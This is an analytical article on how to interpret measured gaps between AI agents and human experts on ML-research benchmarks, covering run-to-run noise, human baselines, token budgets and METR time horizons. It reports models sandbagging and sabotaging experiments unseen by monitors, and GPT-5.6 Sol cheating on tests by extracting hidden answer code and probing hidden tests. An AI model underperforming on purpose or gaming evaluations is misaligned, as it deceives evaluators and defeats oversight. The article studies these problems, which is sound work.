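The 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's index covers all of the company's research work, whereas OpenAI's rate covers only tasks that researchers gave to agents. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46% of that half, agents would have done 23% of the total. OpenAI's rate also excludes any task in which a person had to intervene, while Anthropic's definition of leading allows human supervision.

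Anthropic made the ratings partly with Claude. A model can rate thousands of tasks consistently, but it might overstate Claude's contribution, especially if the records describe what Claude did in more detail than what people decided in conversation. If the ratings overstated it equally in February and August, the increase in the index would still be meaningful. But a larger share of the work may have left detailed records by August, which could raise the index even if the raters applied the same standard.

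OpenAI and Anthropic are both reporting on themselves, using private records and methods they chose. OpenAI had also publicly promised an automated research intern by September, so it had a reason to look for evidence of one. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

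METR's October assessment of Anthropic is a partial outside check. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined benchmark tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But it had no controlled experiment separating that effect from other causes. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

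## How much confidence a measured gap can bear

Chance could easily explain Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 on PostTrainBench, but not the gap between Opus 4.6 and the official models. Repeating the runs can show whether a gap is due to chance, but it can't correct a human reference that is too weak or too strong, an agent that the researchers ran badly, or a result that depends on the choice of scoring rule. These errors can be much larger than the random variation between runs.

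### Chance

An average over a few runs has a standard error, which is the typical distance between that average and the one that endless runs would give. It equals the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of their number. Rank and colleagues ran both agents three times on every pairing:

| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 ÷ √3 = 1.04 |
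| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 ÷ √3 = 1.39 |

The agents are 1.8 points apart, which is about one standard error of the difference (√(1.04² + 1.39²) ≈ 1.7). Two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about a third of the time, so these results don't settle which agent is better. For the same difference to equal two standard errors, each agent would need about twelve sets of runs instead of three. At the paper's prices, the nine extra sets would cost up to about $14,000 for Opus 4.6 alone.

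The official models scored 51.1, which is 27.9 points above Opus 4.6. That gap is about 27 times the standard error of Opus 4.6's score. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be as high as 11. Even then, the gap would be more than four standard errors.

These calculations cover only reruns of the same agents on the same tests. A different choice of tests could change the result much more. Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 comes entirely from the function-calling test. Without that test, and with the paper's weights for the other six, both agents average 18.9, while the official models average 48.4.

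Opus 4.6 closed an average of 36% of the gap across the seven tests, with results ranging from 9% to 89%. Run-to-run variation alone gives that average a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. If the tests were a random sample of those a benchmark might include, the standard error would be about 11 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 63%. They were not a random sample, so these estimates are only a rough guide. More runs or tests would not resolve whether it is fair to compare ten hours of work with something that took thousands of GPU-hours to produce.

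On a single test, the standard deviation of an agent's results can be larger than their average. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8 on function calling, with a standard deviation of 50.8. Three results of 89.5, 1.5 and 1.5 would give those figures, and the two low results would be no better than an untrained model's. If those were the results, none was close to the average, and listing all three would be more useful than reporting it.

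Other tests of agents are noisy too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers used. According to the paper, reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran each of 432 agent setups five times on each of four scientific tasks. The setups differed in model, time limit, instructions and other settings. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same setup.

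Keeping only the best run, as in InnovationEval, makes the gap look smaller than it is. An average over all runs doesn't have this problem, because chance alone doesn't bias an average.

### The people in the comparison

The human score is also uncertain when few people take part. In the physics example from the start, twelve engineers averaged 50 and the agent scored 44, which closed 80% of the gap between the starting score of 20 and the engineers' average. If the engineers' scores had a standard deviation of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about 44 to 56. Over that interval, the share of the gap closed by the agent would range from 66% to 101%.

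Many studies have far fewer than twelve people per task. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, had two. Its agent scored below the better of the two on most tasks, yet neither people nor the agent were consistently ahead. The better of two people is a harder reference to match than the average person, and researchers sometimes select much more strongly than that. If the engineers' scores followed a bell curve, the physics result would change like this:

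| Human reference | Typical score | Share of the gap the agent closed |
|---|---|---|
| Average engineer | 50 | 80% |
| Better of two engineers | 56 | 67% |
| Engineer at the 80th percentile | 58 | 62% |
| Best of twelve engineers | 66 | 52% |

Comparing an agent only with strong human performers makes it look worse, but there can be good reasons to do so. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online and found that their scores often reflected effort rather than ability, so it used the 80th percentile as its human score. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which compares how people and agents learn unfamiliar games, paid students to play and gave bonuses for the highest scores. It then measured agents against the top one, three and five of each game's 21 to 30 players. Neither study involved machine-learning research, but poorly motivated experts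 would lower the human score there too and make agents look better.

Unfamiliar tools and short time limits can also make experts look weak. A researcher who normally works with her own scripts and computing cluster may spend much of an eight-hour test learning someone else's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording participants' experience with the tools, their technical setup and their skill before the study begins. It advises testing skill with a task as well as asking participants about it, because expertise and familiarity with AI are likely to influence the results most.

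In AppSci-Bench, people had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agent. Because AI assistance raises the human score, the comparison shows what a person adds to that model but gives little evidence of how well people do without it.

When people judge the work instead of attempting it, knowing that an AI wrote a paper may affect their verdict.

### Scores as lower bounds

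Poor elicitation makes an agent look weaker and the gap look larger. The clearest measurements of this come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow:

| Test | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
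| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two software tests already had generous limits, which may explain why more tokens helped so little there. HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, yet its gain was also small, which shows that extra computing doesn't always help.

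Some of the improvement came from allowing many answers. The models could submit up to 999, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the best. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. When the researchers instead counted only the first or last answer from runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores that count the best answer therefore overstate what someone could get from a model if they had no reliable way to choose among its answers.

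Token limits affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have recorded only failures. AISI also found that each doubling of the token limit on its cyber tasks raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a score is still rising at the token limit, the agent could have done better with more tokens.

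The token limit also affects how quickly AI seems to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that progress on cyber tasks looked about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A benchmark that keeps the same low limit for years could therefore understate how fast the gap is closing.

But more generous settings can also lower a score. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave small and medium-sized models up to 20 minutes instead of five, more runs produced an answer, but the answers were worse on average. The instructions mattered more than the time limit or model size, except with Claude Sonnet 5, where the time limit mattered most. A setup that works well for one model may therefore underestimate what another can do.

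Experts would probably also score higher under better conditions, such as a month instead of a day, tools they know and a colleague to consult. Their score is therefore a lower bound, like the agent's, and an agent that would match it if run better might still fall short of what experts can do. Researchers need to put similar effort into getting the best out of both.

### Deliberate underperformance

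A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make the gap look larger than it is, and giving the model more time or tokens might not reveal what it can really do.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites research in which models underperformed on selected abilities when instructed to, and a 2024 study that reported that some models underperformed as part of spontaneous scheming. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study closer to the comparisons here, in which models sabotaged machine-learning experiments and AI monitors with no special preparation did not detect the sabotage.

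Reports differ on whether models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being instructed to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sandbag when prompted but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs. The disagreement may partly reflect different definitions, since a model can behave strategically in an artificial scenario without doing so in ordinary tests.

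One possible check for deliberate underperformance comes from psychologists' tests for faked memory problems. Someone who knows nothing should score about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so someone who scores 5% on 100 questions almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this check on small language models. Models told to do badly mostly favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the check could miss them.

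A model can also score below chance for an innocent reason, as PostTrainBench's untrained models did by formatting their answers wrongly. Open-ended tasks have no chance level, so checking for below-chance scores has no direct equivalent there.

None of the comparisons here provides good evidence that deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) explains the gap. GPT-5.4 improved by eight points on PostTrainBench after a message telling it to continue, and the simplest explanation is that it had been stopping early. That doesn't rule out sandbagging in other tests.

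### What a time horizon measures

How researchers score rule-breaking can matter more than chance or elicitation. The most extreme example involves METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, however long the model takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it. METR runs a model on 228 software tasks, then fits a curve in which *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

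log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, the left side is zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β). If α is 3 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same model succeeds 73% of the time on 16-minute tasks and 27% of the time on 256-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is about nine minutes. Anyone quoting a time horizon therefore has to say which success rate it uses.

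The human times are also uncertain. About four engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one engineer took two hours, another took eight, and two failed, the task would count as four hours long. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter, which lowers the horizon of a model that can do them. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate.

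Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks got only slightly harder for AI as their length increased from about two minutes to 30, then much harder beyond that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

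METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Each method has a different bias. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, so it may make the horizon too short. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, so it probably makes the horizon too long. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for estimating the horizon. So little information was left that the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

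The formula helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose β is 0.5 and a different scoring rule raises the success rate on tasks of one length from 30% to 70%. If the rule shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount at every task length, the horizon becomes about ten times as long.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The result depended too heavily on which attempts it identified as cheating and how it counted them, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where its tasks measure reliably. METR also says that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Its earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was two hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range is also wide, but its upper end is less than five times its lower end. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end is eight times the lower end with the usual method and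 almost 900 times with the cheating attempts left out.

The choice of method also affects how GPT-5.6 compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate from METR's usual method would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas an estimate of 270 hours would be far higher.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

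Cheating isn't limited to one model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. As with PostTrainBench, undetected cheating or contamination makes the gap look smaller, while resetting flagged runs to the base model's score may make it look larger.

### From small tests to frontier research

Even an accurately measured gap describes only the tasks in the test. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents do much worse than experts under the same conditions, they probably can't automate the experts' work. A low score supports this conclusion only if the researchers ran the agent well. Matching experts on RE-Bench wouldn't show that agents can automate the work, because the benchmark's tasks are smaller than real research projects and have clearer goals and faster feedback.

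PostTrainBench is limited in similar ways. It uses small models, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that ten hours on one GPU doesn't reflect how long real post-training takes or the need to spread training across many GPUs.

Longer experiments also allow less trial and error. In 48 hours, an agent can run 96 half-hour experiments one after another, but only one that takes two days. An agent that succeeds by trying many small changes would lose most of that advantage on a large training run, where each failure uses far more time and compute and people would think harder about what to try first.

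Small tests probably predict how well an agent does routine engineering better than they predict whether it will have new ideas. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) repeated Claude Opus 4.6's attempts to improve scientific models. Gains from engineering, such as switching to a stronger pre-trained model, were similar each time. Gains that depended on a new insight varied more from run to run. For gains of this second kind, the average of a few runs is a poor guide to whether an agent will make a discovery, and one impressive run is weak evidence of how often the agent would repeat it.

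Agents can also do well on several tasks and fail on one that looks similar. In three of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, the agent did best by finding and using a specialist scientific model. Completed runs closed an average of 75% to 85% of the gap to the specialist's published-style result. In the fourth task, the specialist was worse than the agent's own language model, which could answer 97% of the questions correctly. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs anyway and averaged only 69%. Because the first three tasks rewarded using a specialist model, success on them did not show that agents would also use a bad one.

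Testing agents on longer projects would help, but it is expensive. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, and that it can use billions on one that takes a week. Affordable tests are therefore likely to be short. AISI also finds that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, but the longer projects that matter most for frontier research often lack a quick way to check progress.

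Similarly, Kwa and colleagues' forecast that AI will automate month-long software tasks within five years holds only if their results generalise to real work.

### What a report has to state

A reader needs several details to interpret a gap, and many reports leave some of them out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. Most of what such standards ask for applies equally to machine-learning research:

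1. **The scores behind the gap.** A report should give the starting score, the agent's score and the human score in their original units, so that readers can recalculate the gap from a different starting point.
2. **The people.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks for their number, qualifications and recruitment, how long they had, and how their test differed from the agent's. Readers also need to know what the researchers paid them, which AI tools they used, and whether the human score is an average or the best result.
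3. **The agent's setup.** This includes the model, scaffold, prompt, hardware, time limit and number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of computing budgets, which shows whether the agent was still improving when it stopped.
4. **The runs.** *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks how researchers chose the number of runs and what size of difference they could detect. A report should also say how many runs produced nothing usable.
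5. **The scoring rules.** If agents cheated, the report should say how often, how the researchers detected it, and what the result would be under other reasonable rules, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.
6. **The tasks.** Readers need to know how the researchers selected them and what feedback the agent received.

A short paragraph could report most of this for the physics example. In five runs of ten hours on one H100, the agent raised the base model's score from 20 to an average of 44, with a standard deviation of 3. The score was still rising when time ran out, and the agent broke no rules in any run. Twelve paid engineers with the same time, machine and AI assistant averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the company's official model scores 80.

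From that paragraph, a reader could calculate that the agent closed 80% of the gap to the average engineer and 40% of the gap to the official model. The reader could also see that 44 is probably a lower bound, that the engineers' average is less certain than the agent's, and that only the engineers worked under the same limits as the agent.
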